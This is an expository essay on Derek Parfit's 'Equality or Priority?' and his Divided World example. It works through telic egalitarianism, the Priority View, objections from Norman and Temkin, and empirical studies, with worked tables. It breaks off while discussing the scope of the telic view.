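# Parfit's Divided World: is inequality bad in itself, or do the worse off simply matter more?

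## Parfit's lecture and the question it asks

Philosophers who study the ethics of distribution compare outcomes that differ in how well off people are, and ask which is better or which we ought to bring about. Many people believe a smaller total of well-being can be better than a larger one if it is spread more evenly. In *Equality or Priority?*, Derek Parfit (1995) argued that this belief can rest on either of two ideas, which philosophers had often failed to distinguish. One is that it is bad that some people are worse off than others. The other is that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off, and would matter just as much if nobody else were better off.

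Parfit begins with a case from Thomas Nagel's essay "Equality", in his book *Mortal Questions* (1979). Nagel imagines that he has two children, the first healthy and happy, the second suffering from a painful handicap. The family could move to a city, where the second child could receive special treatment, or to a suburb, where the first would flourish. Nagel stipulates that the first child would gain substantially more from the suburb than the second would from the city. He still thinks it "more urgent to benefit the second child", and he calls moving to the city an egalitarian decision, though he allows that other considerations might outweigh the urgency.

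Nagel gave no numbers, but Parfit supplied some. He set them out as a table in *Equality and Priority* (Parfit 1997), a shorter version of the lecture. The last two columns here are simple arithmetic on his figures.

| | First child | Second child | Sum | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move to the city | 20 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Move to the suburb | 25 | 9 | 34 | 16 |

Whoever chooses the city gives up five units of good for one child to secure one unit for the other, and should be able to say why. The city narrows the gap between the children from 16 to 10, but it also raises the worse-off child from 9 to 10. His claim might therefore rest on equality or on how badly off he is, and in this family both favor the city. To tell which reason matters, suppose that an only child at 9 could be raised to 10. The special urgency of helping him should disappear if it came from the gap, and stay the same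 if it came from his low level. Parfit suspects that Nagel, despite his talk of equality, would find the help just as urgent.

### Levels and units

The figures stand for how well off each person is. One person can be worse off than another by being poorer, less happy or less healthy, by having fewer opportunities or by dying younger, and Parfit does not choose between these. He assumes only that some people can be worse off than others in ways that matter morally, and that these differences come in degrees. He treats the figures as rough, since he doubts that there could be precise differences, even in principle, between how well off two people are. He means the table to show only that the choice makes much more difference to the first child and that the second child is much worse off either way.

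Each extra unit is a roughly equal benefit to whoever receives it, so a person who rises from 9 to 10 gains about as much as one who rises from 99 to 100. Without this assumption, we could not ask whether a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off. If the step from 9 to 10 were the bigger benefit, someone who favoured it might simply be favouring the bigger benefit, and we would learn nothing about what he thinks of distribution. Nagel similarly stipulates that the handicapped child would gain less, so a preference for helping him cannot be a preference for doing the most good.

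For this reason, the units cannot be money or any other resource. The same sum usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one, which economists call diminishing marginal utility. Suppose a sum would raise one person from 10 to 14, or another from 50 to 51. Someone who cares only about the size of benefits will give it to the first person, who gains 4 rather than 1. By repeating this choice, he may end up distributing money quite evenly without caring about equality. Parfit's units measure how much people benefit from the money. Using them doesn't commit him to the view that only happiness counts, since the benefits might be years of life, education, or anything else we take to be morally important.

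This assumes a lot about well-being. We must be able to say that one person's loss is larger than another's gain, not merely that one person is better off than the other. If we knew only that the first child was better off than the second in both places, we could not tell whether he stood to lose more from the city than the second stood to gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) notes that neither utilitarianism nor its rival, the Priority View, is well defined without such comparisons of differences. Anyone who doubts that these comparisons make sense therefore disagrees with most parties to the debate, not just Parfit.

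### The utilitarian choice

Utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of benefits, whoever receives them. If we write *w*₁(*x*) for the first person's level in outcome *x*, *w*₂(*x*) for the second person's, and so on for all *N* people, utilitarians rank outcomes by

*U*(*x*) = *w*₁(*x*) + *w*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ(*x*), with *n* = *N*.

In Nagel's case, the children's total is 34 in the suburb and 30 in the city, so utilitarians choose the suburb. The difference of 4 is the first child's gain of 5 minus the second child's loss of 1. How well off each child is to begin with doesn't matter. If the second child were at 110 in the city and 109 in the suburb, far above his sibling, the suburb's total would still be 4 higher.

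Utilitarians can nevertheless strongly favour the badly off in practice. People who are suffering or destitute are often easier to help, so helping them first does more good. Parfit is interested in people who would give priority to the badly off even when help does less for them than for others. They accept a smaller sum of benefits for the sake of a better distribution, and he asks what makes that distribution better.

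### Desert, entitlement and Nozick's objection

Some philosophers object to comparing outcomes in this way at all. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian Robert Nozick argued that anyone who asks for the best distribution has already assumed that there is something to distribute. In his view, most goods belong to particular people who have a claim to them, so we can't judge whether a situation is just without knowing how each person came by what he has. A list of how well off each person is leaves that out. Others make the same complaint about desert. They hold that justice means giving people their due, which depends on what they have done.

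Parfit sets this aside rather than trying to refute it. He stipulates that in his cases nobody deserves to be better off than anybody else and nobody has a special claim to the goods. Some cases are like that, and we can ask afterwards how widely his conclusions apply. Nagel's family fits the stipulation, since neither child has earned the city or the suburb. Parfit believes, as he takes John Rawls to believe, that most cases are fundamentally of this kind, but he puts off the argument for that. A reader who sides with Nozick could accept nearly everything in the lecture but think it applies only to a rather small class of goods.

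Parfit stipulates that questions of desert do not come up, not that everyone is equally deserving. If everyone were equally deserving, making them equally well off might only give each person what he or she deserved as an individual, and the argument for equality would involve no comparison between people.

He simplifies in other ways too. The same people exist in every outcome he compares, which sets aside the problem of how to value extra lives. Each outcome would result from the same kind of act, and none would continue the status quo, so that nobody's judgement depends on the difference between doing and allowing or on attachment to the way things are. The equality he discusses is equality in how well off people are. Equality before the law, political equality and equal rights are very important, Parfit says, but someone can believe in all of them and still have no view about the two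 children.

### Better in one way, better all things considered

An outcome is *in one way better* than another if it is better in some one respect. It is *better all things considered* if it is better once we have weighed every respect. Parfit illustrates the difference with three outcomes:

| | One half of the people | The other half | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First outcome | 150 | 150 | 150 | 0 |
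| Second outcome | 199 | 200 | 199.5 | 1 |
| Third outcome | 101 | 200 | 150.5 | 99 |

Someone who values both equality and the sum of benefits will think the second outcome is worse in one way than everyone at 150, because it contains a little inequality. She will still think it better all things considered, since each person is 49 or 50 units better off. The third outcome is better in one way than everyone at 150, because the average is half a unit higher. But half the people are 49 units worse off and the gap between the two halves is 99, so she will very likely think it worse all things considered.

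A person can thus think an outcome is bad in one way and still choose it, or good in one way and still reject it. Disputes about equality easily go wrong when a critic shows that some equal outcome would be terrible and thinks this refutes people who said only that something about it was good. Parfit offers no formula for how much weight equality should have against the sum. He asks how high *N* must be for an outcome with half the people at 200 and half at *N* to be better than one with everyone at 150, and he thinks we may find it hard to say when *N* is between about 120 and 150.

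### Three views

Philosophers who reject the utilitarian choice can hold any of three positions. Telic egalitarians hold that inequality is bad in itself and so makes an outcome worse. Deontic egalitarians hold that we should sometimes aim for equality for a moral reason other than making the outcome better, usually justice. Prioritarians, who accept what Parfit calls the Priority View, hold that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are, regardless of how well off anyone else is. All three might send Nagel's family to the city. Parfit devised the Divided World to tell them apart. In it, one half of humanity is better off than the other, and neither half knows the other exists.

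### The lecture and its forerunners

Parfit (1942–2017) spent his working life at All Souls College, Oxford. In *Derek Parfit*, a memoir for the British Academy, Dancy (2020) writes that after *Reasons and Persons* appeared in 1984, Parfit was among the three or four most respected moral philosophers of his time. By 1991 he was developing his ideas on distribution in an unpublished manuscript, *On giving priority to the worse off*. He gave the Lindley Lecture at the University of Kansas on 21 November that year, and the university's philosophy department published it in 1995 as a 42-page pamphlet.

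Parfit's 1997 article in the journal *Ratio* is, by his own account, a "greatly shortened" version of the lecture. It omits, among other things, a long discussion of inherited talent and an appendix on Rawls. Matthew Clayton and Andrew Williams reprinted the full lecture, *Equality or Priority?*, in their 2000 anthology *The Ideal of Equality*. For that reprint, Parfit included some of the changes he had made for the article, among them the table of Nagel's choice. He returned to the subject in *Another Defence of the Priority View* (2012), published in a special issue of *Utilitas*.

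Parfit did not claim to have invented the Priority View. In a note to the lecture, he lists five philosophers who had suggested something like it: Thomas Scanlon, in a 1976 article on Nozick; Dennis McKerlie, in "Egalitarianism" (1984); Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986); David Wiggins, in "Claims of Need"; and Harry Frankfurt, in "Equality as a Moral Ideal". Elsewhere, though, he cites Raz and Frankfurt for a narrower view, which gives priority to the badly off as a group over the well off as a group. His own version applies at every level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds Paul Weirich and Larry Temkin, both writing in 1983, and some economists, who had the idea but not the name. Adler and Norheim, in *Prioritarianism in Practice*, agree that Parfit was not the first philosopher to discuss the view, but they date wide debate about it from his work.

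The word "prioritarianism" is usually credited to Temkin. According to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia and so not the strongest source, he called the idea "extended humanitarianism" in his 1983 doctoral thesis, and the new word first appeared in his essay "Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection". That essay came out in the 2000 anthology, but Parfit's earlier pamphlet already calls people who hold the view "Prioritarians", so Temkin can be credited only with the name of the doctrine. Parfit thanks Temkin in the pamphlet's first note, and the two may well have discussed the word before either published it.

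## The Divided World and what it is built to test

Nagel's two children grow up in the same house. In the suburb, the second child would see every day how much better his sibling's life was, and he might envy his sibling or think less of himself. Their parents would have to live with having put the healthy child first. Someone who prefers the city may be thinking of any of these things, so her preference is poor evidence of whether she minds the inequality itself. Parfit wanted an example in which some people are worse off than others but the two groups have no other connection.

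In the Divided World, humanity consists of two groups of equal size, and neither knows that the other exists. Parfit writes, "Perhaps the Atlantic has not yet been crossed." We compare an unequal state, with everyone in one group at 100 and everyone in the other at 200, and an equal state, with everyone at the same level. Parfit set that level at 140 in the lecture and raised it to 145 in the 1997 article. The last three columns follow from these levels.

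| | One half | The other half | Average | Gain to the worse-off half | Loss to the better-off half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal state | 100 | 200 | 150 | | |
| Equal state (1991) | 140 | 140 | 140 | 40 | 60 |
| Equal state (1997) | 145 | 145 | 145 | 45 | 55 |

With the 1991 figures, the better-off half lose one and a half units for every unit that the worse-off half gain. With the 1997 figures they lose about 1.2, so someone who hesitates to accept equality at 140 might accept it at 145. Both levels have to lie between 100 and 150, because that is the only range in which the worse off gain while the sum of benefits falls. If everyone were at 100, the worse-off half would gain nothing. If everyone were at 150, the two states would contain the same sum, and above 150 the equal state would contain more, so a preference for it would not show what a person thinks of distribution.

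Parfit writes that the unequal state is in one way better, since people are on average better off, but that we "may believe" it is worse all things considered. He asks how someone who holds this belief could explain it, but gives no argument for the belief itself.

### What the ocean keeps out

Many objections to inequality concern its consequences. It breeds conflict and envy, it can damage the self-respect of those at the bottom, and it can put some people in the power of others. In the Divided World it does none of these things. The people at 100 have never heard of the better-off group, and everyone they meet is also at 100, so they have no one to envy or feel inferior to. If there were rich and poor within each group, envy and humiliation would return.

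Even if neither half knows the other exists, one could still harm the other, for instance by polluting a sea that both depend on. Parfit therefore adds that the two halves are "quite unconnected". Nobody at 200 has power over anybody at 100, and the better-off half did not reach 200 at the other half's expense.

Because of the ocean, the inequality also involves no wrongdoing. Nobody deliberately produced it or maintains it, and the people at 200 have not refused to share with the people at 100, because they don't know those people exist. As in all Parfit's examples, questions of desert and entitlement do not arise either. We therefore cannot object that someone has treated the worse-off half unfairly, so deontic egalitarians have no grounds for objecting to the inequality.

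A person's level already accounts for inequality's effects on him, because it measures how well off he is, taking everything into account. If envy made the worse off more miserable, their level of 100 would already reflect that misery, and marking the unequal state down again for envy would count it twice. But readers do not reliably keep to this rule. When told that some people have half as much of everything good as their neighbours, we imagine resentment regardless of the figures, and it is easier not to if the neighbours live across an uncrossed sea. A deeper reason for the ocean is that some of the goods that people claim for equality belong to a community as a whole. These need not appear in any individual's level, so the figures could not screen them out.

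Parfit rejects the view that being worse off than others is a misfortune in itself, even for someone who never finds out. A person in the worse-off half of the Divided World would gain by rising to the level of the people across the ocean, so it is bad for her that she is not as well off as they are. But it does not follow that their being so well off is bad for her, since her life would go no better if they sank to her level or had never existed. Parfit claims that every plausible theory of what is in a person's interests supports this answer, though he doesn't go through the theories. If he is right, the gap itself does not harm the worse-off half, who lack only the extra 40 or 45 units they would have in the equal state.

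### Nagel's arguments for equality

Parfit needs this much isolation because he thinks that even Nagel, who set out to defend the intrinsic value of equality, ended up defending something else. Nagel mentions two kinds of argument, one of which he calls individualistic because it appeals to what is good or bad for individuals. One such argument is that inequality weakens the self-respect of people who are worse off. On Parfit's account, the loss of self-respect is what is bad here and inequality is only its cause, so someone who cared nothing for equality could regret that loss just as much.

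Some individualistic claims are harder to separate from a belief in equality. Suppose we think it bad for people to be servile or too deferential, even if they do not mind and all their desires are met. Parfit grants that our idea of a good life would then be partly egalitarian, but he denies that we would be valuing equality for its own sake. We would be objecting to inequality because it makes people servile, which is bad for them.

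Nagel's other kind of argument, which he calls communitarian, is that equality is good for society as a whole because it is "a condition of the right kind of relations among its members". Equality allows fraternal attitudes and sympathies to form. Parfit points out that if these relations were good only because they were good for people, this would be another individualistic argument. To be a different argument, it must treat the relations as valuable in themselves, in which case equality matters because it helps to bring them about.

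In the Divided World, neither argument gives us any reason to prefer the equal state. The worse-off half, at 100, lose no self-respect by comparison with the others, and no fraternal feeling could join the two halves, because neither knows the other exists. Anyone who still thinks the equal state is better must believe something that Nagel's arguments leave out.

A communitarian could object that "effect" is the wrong word. On one view of fellowship, standing as equals is part of being fellow citizens, just as keeping faith is part of friendship rather than one of its causes. Equality would then be part of something valuable. This would not change the verdict on the Divided World, where there is no fellowship for equality to be part of. But the ocean between the two populations rules out both side effects and the relationships in which, on this view, equality has its value. People who hold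 the view may reasonably ask why their beliefs about equality should carry over to such a case.

### From the judgement to its explanation

Parfit spreads his reasoning over several parts of the lecture. Put together, it has four steps:

1. The equal state is, all things considered, better than the unequal state.
2. Utilitarians cannot say so. If we take one person from each half, their levels add up to 300 in the unequal state and only 280 in the equal state, or 290 with the later figure.
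3. The effects of the inequality cannot explain the judgement, because it has none.
4. So whoever makes the judgement must either think that inequality is bad in itself or have a special concern for people who are worse off.

Parfit first presents the case as if inequality were the only possible objection to the unequal state. To claim that this state is worse *because of its inequality*, he writes, we must claim that the inequality is in itself bad. Here he uses the case to separate people who value equality for its own sake from people who value its effects. Ten pages later, after discussing views about justice, he returns to the same figures and drops the assumption that the objection must be to the inequality. We might instead prefer the equal state because we are "especially concerned about those people who are worse off".

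The two explanations appeal to different facts about the same figures. A telic egalitarian thinks that removing the gap of 100 between the two halves matters more than the ten-unit drop in the average. A prioritarian ignores the gap and compares the worse-off half's gain of 40, starting from 100, with the better-off half's loss of 60, starting from 200. If he gives enough priority to people at a lower level, he will judge that the smaller gain outweighs the larger loss. Someone could also accept both reasons for choosing the equal state.

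We can't tell which explanation is right from the judgement that the equal state is better, because a move to 140 both closes the gap and raises the worse-off half, just as the city did for Nagel's children. The only-child test works here too. If the far side of the ocean were empty, a prioritarian would think it just as important to raise the people at 100 to 140, while someone who felt less urgency would learn that the gap was part of what had troubled her. We could also suppose that the people at 200 fell to 100 while the others stayed where they were. That would remove the gap without helping anyone, and Parfit uses cases like it to argue against the telic view.

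The argument works by elimination, so it depends on having a complete list of candidates. A person might give priority to the badly off as a group without holding that benefits matter more at every lower level. If she counts people at 100 as badly off, she will prefer the equal state. Someone who gave absolute priority to the worst off would also prefer it, even if everyone in it were at only 101. Both have a special concern for the worse off, so they fit the wording of the last step, but neither holds the graded Priority View that Parfit later develops. The argument also doesn't work in reverse, because a person who finds the unequal state no worse may still object to inequality within a single community.

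Some readers have taken the Divided World as a difficulty for egalitarians, because they think egalitarians have no grounds to object to inequality between strangers. The economist S. Subramanian, in the chapter *Equality, Priority, and Distributional Judgements* (2021), replies that egalitarians can justify preferring the smaller, equally shared sum even there. Parfit agrees, since the telic explanation is such a justification. They disagree about how to classify people who look only at absolute levels. Parfit says such people do not believe in equality, though he allows that we might call them egalitarians in a looser sense. Subramanian thinks that those who look at absolute levels and those who look at relative levels are two types of egalitarian. If he is right, both explanations of the judgement are egalitarian, though they appeal to different facts.

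### Can we judge a case with no society in it?

Richard Norman, a philosopher whose paper appeared in the same 1997 issue of *Ratio*, said he did not know whether the unequal state is worse, and he did not think this was just a fact about himself. He argued that we judge equality and inequality within a social context, and that once we abstract from it "it is no longer clear how to answer" the question. This is close to the communitarian's complaint. Parfit leaves out the social context because he thinks it might confuse us about inequality, but Norman thinks that context is what made inequality a moral question.

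Parfit answered in a footnote. He agreed that it is not obvious whether the inequality is bad, but denied that this is because we cannot make value judgements about such examples. The unequal state would clearly be better than one with half the people at 100 and half at 50, and clearly worse than one with everyone at 200. We can easily make both comparisons without a social context.

The reply defeats a sweeping version of the objection, on which a bare list of levels gives us nothing to evaluate. It does less against what Norman wrote. Compare what happens to each half:

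| Unequal state (100 and 200) compared with | One half | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| Half at 100, half at 50 | 100 in both | 200 instead of 50 |
| Everyone at 200 | 100 instead of 200 | 200 in both |
| Everyone at 140 | 100 instead of 140 | 200 instead of 140 |

In both of Parfit's comparisons, one half are equally well off in both states and the other half are better off in one. We can therefore see which state is better without weighing one person's gain against another's loss. Equality has little effect on our ranking, since we rank the unequal state higher even though its gap of 100 is twice the gap between people at 100 and people at 50. Norman can accept both rankings and still say that he cannot rank the unequal state against one with everyone at 140. In that comparison, one half gain and the other half lose, so we have to decide whose claim matters more.

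A better reply would use a pair of states in which the interests of the two halves conflict but the answer still seems clear. Suppose that everyone would be at 149.9 in the equal state. The worse-off half would then gain 49.9 and the better-off half would lose 50.1, so the sum of benefits would be slightly smaller. Many people would easily prefer this state to the unequal one, even though oceans separate the two halves. If they do, they can make at least one judgement about distribution without a social context, and the difficulty at 140 looks like the ordinary difficulty of weighing one consideration against another. Someone who is not inclined to prefer the equal state even at 149.9 has the doubt that Norman described. Adjusting the figures further will not remove that doubt, so the argument cannot get past its first step for that person.

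### Units of well-being and the habit of money

Another way to resist the first step is to grant that the equal state seems better but say that we misread the numbers. Parfit's units are equal benefits, but in ordinary life we divide money, food or hours of help, which usually do more for people who have less. If we treat units of well-being the same way, we will think that the 40 units gained by the worse-off half are worth more to them than the 60 units are to the people who lose them.

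Greene and Baron (2001), in *Intuitions about declining marginal utility*, tested whether people do this. In two studies, subjects judged the desirability of various distributions of money or life expectancy. They also rated the utility of the outcomes for individuals, meaning how good a given income or length of life would be for a person. Then they judged distributions again, described by those utility ratings instead of dollars or years.

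Suppose, using invented figures, that a subject rates a life of 40 years at 60 points, a life of 60 years at 80 and a life of 80 years at 90. The first twenty extra years add 20 points and the next twenty add only 10, so her ratings already allow for later years adding less. If we then describe people to her only by their ratings, a step from 60 to 70 and a step from 80 to 90 are equal benefits by her own measure. Greene and Baron found that subjects still gave less weight to changes near the top of the scale. Their judgements showed the same decline for utility ratings as for money and years, as if each extra unit of utility were worth less than the one before.

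This result is not by itself evidence of a mistake, because a prioritarian in the experiment would have discounted the higher ratings on purpose. On the Priority View, as Parfit puts it, utility has "diminishing marginal moral importance". Greene and Baron think their subjects were instead wrongly applying to utility a rule of thumb that works well for goods. They suggest that this error may explain one classic objection to the distributions that utilitarians favour.

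Two details of Greene and Baron's results support their interpretation. Someone who believed in priority and distinguished goods from utility would discount twice when she judged dollars or years, once because extra goods do less for people who have plenty, and again because benefits to the well off matter less. She would discount utility ratings only once. Her judgements should therefore decline faster for goods than for ratings, yet Greene and Baron report an equivalent decline, as we would expect if people applied a single habit to whatever scale they were given. In one experiment, subjects were also risk averse about utility when they judged gambles, much as people are about money. Concern for the worse off of two people cannot easily explain caution about a gamble, though some philosophers would say that a similar concern applies to a single person's possible futures.

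If a reader of the Divided World makes this mistake, the argument by elimination fails in her case. She thinks that in the move to 140 the gains are larger than the losses. The equal state would then contain the greater sum, and a utilitarian would prefer it too. Her misunderstanding of the figures is enough to explain her judgement, without any belief in equality or priority. Bare numbers such as 100 and 200 seem especially likely to cause this mistake, since they look like incomes and Parfit doesn't describe the lives behind them. Nagel's example invites a similar mistake, because it is hard to believe that a child in pain would gain less from treatment than his healthy sibling would from a garden.

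The experiments do not affect Parfit's conditional claim. He asks what we must believe if we take each unit to be an equal benefit and still think the equal state better, and the answer does not depend on the habits of careless readers. The experiments do affect how much the judgement is worth as evidence. A first impression is weak support for either explanation, since it may come from a sound rule about money. The judgement is better evidence when someone has noticed the temptation, corrected for it and found her preference unchanged.

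In a more recent survey that asked about well-being directly, *What is the public's social welfare function?*, Layard and Oparina (2026) questioned a representative sample of 2,068 people in the United Kingdom about distributions of life satisfaction, which they say no published study had done before. They measured each respondent's aversion to inequality with a single number, which is zero for someone who cares only about the total and rises as the person gives more weight to those at the bottom. The median was 0.48. Someone with that value ranks outcomes roughly by the sum of the square roots of people's life satisfaction, and gives a one-unit gain for the least satisfied about twice the weight of the same gain for the most satisfied.

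If we apply the square-root rule to one person from each half of the Divided World, the unequal state, with people at 100 and 200, scores 10 + 14.14 = 24.14. Everyone at 140 scores 23.66, and everyone at 145 scores 24.08. So the median respondent would dislike inequality and yet prefer the unequal state to both of Parfit's equal ones, though the margin at 145 is tiny. The result also depends on where the scale starts, which Parfit does not say. If his 100 and 200 were 50 and 150 units above the zero point of life satisfaction, the same rule would rank everyone at 145 above the unequal state, but everyone at 140 still below it.

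This is some evidence that ordinary opinion leans the way Parfit supposes, though perhaps not far enough to reach his verdict. It does not rule out Greene and Baron's suspicion, because people who discounted points of satisfaction out of habit would produce the same kind of curve as people who cared about the worse off. Respondents who pictured a single society may also have been thinking of envy and resentment. And someone who minds the gap between the top and the bottom could have a value of 0.48, but so could someone who would care just as much about the people at the bottom if there were no one above them.

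## The view that inequality is bad in itself

Someone who prefers the equal state because the unequal one has a gap between its two halves accepts what Parfit calls the Principle of Equality, the claim that it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. People who accept this principle are telic egalitarians. "Telic" is short for "teleological", which fits because they think we should aim for equality to make the outcome better.

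In a note, Parfit says we might add the words "through no fault or choice of theirs" to the principle. He cites Larry Temkin's 1993 book *Inequality* for the details he leaves out, and Temkin makes these words part of the principle itself. In an essay also titled *Inequality*, Temkin (2001) explains that our concern for equality is one part of our concern for fairness. If he gives one piece of candy to Andrea and two to Rebecca, Andrea will protest that this is unfair. But parents who freely make sacrifices so that their descendants will live better than they did have no such complaint, and neither does a criminal who could have been as well off as others but freely chose a life of crime. Temkin thinks deserved inequalities are not bad at all.

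The added words make no difference to the Divided World, where nobody at 100 chose or deserved to be there, but they raise a puzzle about the phrase "in itself". Parfit writes that when we ask whether a state is in itself bad, "it is irrelevant how it came about", yet we cannot know whether people are worse off through their own choice without knowing how they became worse off. A telic egalitarian can reply that the badness lies in the unfairness of a difference that the worse-off person neither chose nor deserved, rather than in the bare difference between two levels, and that the history is part of that unfairness. She then admits that two equally large gaps can differ in badness because of something other than people's levels.

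People who object to inequality only because it causes conflict, envy or domination value equality instrumentally, as a means. Telic egalitarians think equality has intrinsic value, so they object to inequality even when it has no effects. When inequality has bad effects, they think it is worse than those effects alone would make it. Temkin suggests a way to tell the two attitudes apart. Suppose someone who wants to take from the rich to relieve the suffering of the poor is offered another policy, under which the poor gain just as much and the rich gain too. If she sees no reason to prefer the redistribution, she valued equality only as a means. Temkin thinks this is true of many people who call themselves egalitarians.

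Telic egalitarians will find it hard to persuade someone who does not already think inequality is bad in itself that she has overlooked something. Nagel, in *The Justification of Equality*, remarks that it is difficult to argue for the intrinsic social value of equality "without begging the question". Telic egalitarians can do little more than describe cases in which nothing else seems to be wrong and ask whether we still object. They can at least show that their objection need not come from envy. As Temkin points out, someone who condemns the inequality between clan leaders of the past and their servants does not want what the leaders had, and may well be much better off than any of those leaders.

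### Equality as one value among several

If we cared only about equality, we would be pure egalitarians. We would then have no reason to prefer a world with everyone at 150 to one with everyone at 15, since neither contains any inequality. Nearly all telic egalitarians are therefore pluralists. They also accept what Parfit calls the Principle of Utility, that it is in itself better if people are better off, and they weigh this against the badness of inequality. Parfit's three outcomes, with everyone at 150, half at 199 and half at 200, or half at 101 and half at 200, separate the views:

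| | Best | Next | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure egalitarian | All at 150 | 199 and 200 | 101 and 200 |
| Utilitarian | 199 and 200 | 101 and 200 | All at 150 |
| Most pluralist egalitarians | 199 and 200 | All at 150 | 101 and 200 |

Equality has to be combined with another value, but Temkin doesn't think this is a weakness, because every ideal has terrible implications if we pursue it alone. If we cared only about utility, we would have to torture an innocent person whenever this brought tiny benefits to enough others. If we cared only about justice, we could not falsely imprison an innocent man for five minutes to save a million lives. We don't conclude that utility and justice are worthless, and Temkin thinks we shouldn't conclude this about equality either.

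### A formula for the trade-off

Pluralists must decide how much equality is worth. Write *A* for the average level in an outcome and *G* for the average gap between two people drawn at random. One simple pluralist view gives the outcome the value

*V* = *A* − *k* × *G*,

where *k* is the number of units of average level that we would give up to reduce the average gap by one. Utilitarians set *k* at zero. Parfit offers no such formula, and a pluralist could adopt a different one, but this one shows how much weight on equality his example requires.

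In the unequal state, two people drawn at random are equally likely to come from the same half or from different halves. The gap between them is 0 in the first case and 100 in the second, so *G* is 50 and the state's value is 150 − 50*k*. The equal state has no gaps, so its value is 140. The equal state is better when *k* exceeds 0.2. If the equal level is 145, the 1997 figure, *k* need only exceed 0.1.

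We can check these results by writing the formula as a weighted average. For two groups of equal size, the level of the worse-off half gets weight (1 + *k*)/2 and that of the better-off half gets (1 − *k*)/2. If *k* is 0.2, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, so a unit for the worse off counts one and a half times as much as a unit for the better off. In the move to 140, the losses are also one and a half times the gains, so the formula ranks the two states as equally good.

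The formula also links the Divided World to Parfit's question about when half at *N* and half at 200 would be better than everyone at 150. He found this hard to judge when *N* is between 120 and 150. The two outcomes are equally good at the bottom of that range if *k* is 0.25, and at the top if *k* is 1. Someone who is sure that everyone at 150 is better than half at 120 and half at 200 must therefore set *k* above 0.25, which means she must also prefer the equal state of the Divided World, even if she is unsure of the exact weight. There may be no exact weight, since Parfit suggests in the 1997 article that the relative importance of equality and utility may be imprecise even in principle. If *k* is high enough, an inequality that is worse for no one can make an outcome worse all things considered, a result that Strong Egalitarians accept and Moderate Egalitarians deny.

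The formula treats a gap of 1,000 as equally bad at every level, which Temkin would reject. A person at 1,000 is only half as well off as someone at 2,000, while a person at 1,000,000 is 99.9 per cent as well off as someone at 1,001,000. Temkin concludes that a gap of a given size is worse when the worse-off person is badly off. But he thinks many economists' measures give too much weight to this, because they depend only on proportions. On those measures, a gap of 9 between people at 1 and 10 is as bad as a gap of 900 between people at 100 and 1,000.

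The number of people raises a similar problem. If a second world just like the first came into existence, the average gap would stay the same, but twice as many people would be worse off than others. *The size of inequality and its badness* distinguishes the degree of inequality between pairs of people from its amount. The average gap measures the degree, while the amount grows with the number of people. Most economists think that multiplying the whole population leaves inequality unchanged. Temkin disagrees, because he thinks that if it is bad for one person to be worse off than others through no fault of his own, it should be worse if this is true of more people.

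Another difficulty arises because the average-gap formula weights each person's level by their rank. Stefánsson (2021), in *Should welfare equality be a global priority?*, argues that all such views either agree almost entirely with utilitarianism when little is at stake or reject enormous gains when much is at stake. The average-gap formula doesn't reject enormous gains, but it almost agrees with utilitarianism when little is at stake. With a thousand people and *k* at 0.2, a unit given to one person counts only about a thousandth more than a unit given to the person ranked next above. If these two were the only people in the world, it would count 50% more.

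### Complaints, and why patterns are hard to rank

The average gap is one measure of how unequal an outcome is, but Temkin thinks we should start with individuals. He asks how large a complaint each person has about inequality. The best-off person has no complaint, since nobody is better off, and the worst-off person has the largest. A "complaint" here measures how unfairly a person fares compared with others. Someone can have a complaint without expressing it or even knowing about the comparison, so people in the Divided World can have complaints against no one in particular.

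The size of a person's complaint depends on whom we compare them with. Cowell and Ebert (2002), in *Complaints and inequality*, turned Temkin's ideas into a new class of inequality indices. They list the three comparisons he concentrates on: with the best-off person, with everyone better off, and with the average. We must then combine the complaints, either by adding them up, by adding them with extra weight for the larger ones, or by looking only at those of the worst off. The three comparisons and three ways of combining complaints give nine measures, and Temkin argues that our judgements about equality have at least twelve aspects in all.

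These measures disagree even when there are only two levels. Suppose that there are a hundred people, each at either 100 or 200, and that we vary how many are at 100:

| | Total of complaints, compared with the best off | Total of complaints, compared with the average | Largest complaint, compared with the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people at 100 | 1,000 | 900 | 90 |
| 50 people at 100 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 50 |
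| 90 people at 100 | 9,000 | 900 | 10 |

As the number of people at 100 rises, inequality gets steadily worse if we add up complaints against the best off. It gets worse and then better if we add up shortfalls from the average, and steadily better if we look only at the largest shortfall from the average. The average gap rises from 18 to 50 and then falls back to 18, so by that measure inequality also gets worse and then better.

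Temkin finds something plausible in each ordering. When only a few people are badly off, the inequality may seem especially pointless, because the others could remove it while giving up little. It also singles out a few victims, as a bully does. He suspects that people were slow to recognise discrimination against women partly because it affected half the population. Yet when he asks audiences for the worst periods of inequality in history, one of the most common answers is medieval Europe, which they picture as a few nobles living in luxury above a mass of peasants. *Measuring Inequality by Counting 'Complaints'* found in a questionnaire study that a considerable majority of students gave answers consistent with adding up people's shortfalls from the average, with extra weight for larger shortfalls. This is evidence about which measure people find natural, but it does not show that the other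 measures capture nothing.

With three levels, the measures can rank outcomes differently even when the average and the number of people stay the same. Suppose three people are at 100, 150 and 200 in one outcome, and at 120, 120 and 210 in another. The average is 150 in both. The gaps between each pair of people add up to 200 in the first outcome and 180 in the second, so the second is better on the average-gap formula. But the shortfalls from the average add up to 50 in the first outcome, where one person is below average, and 60 in the second, where two people are. If we add up shortfalls, the first is better. Parfit could ignore this disagreement in the Divided World because he compares the unequal state with perfect equality, in which nobody has a complaint on any measure.

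In the real world, a few people are well off and most are badly off. If we could raise some of the badly off to the level of the well off but had to leave the rest behind, the world would come to resemble the case in which half are at each level. Temkin concludes, to his dismay, that inequality would then almost certainly be worse, considering all its aspects. He would still favour helping those we could, since they would benefit. But if he is right, many programmes that people defend in the name of equality might make inequality worse, and we would need some other reason to support them.

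### Between whom is inequality bad?

A view's scope is the set of people among whom inequality matters on that view. Parfit thinks the natural scope of the telic view is everyone who ever lives, because if it is in itself bad that some people are worse off than others, it should not matter where or when they live. It would then be bad that Inca peasants and Stone Age hunter-gatherers were worse off than we are now, though we never had any dealings with them.

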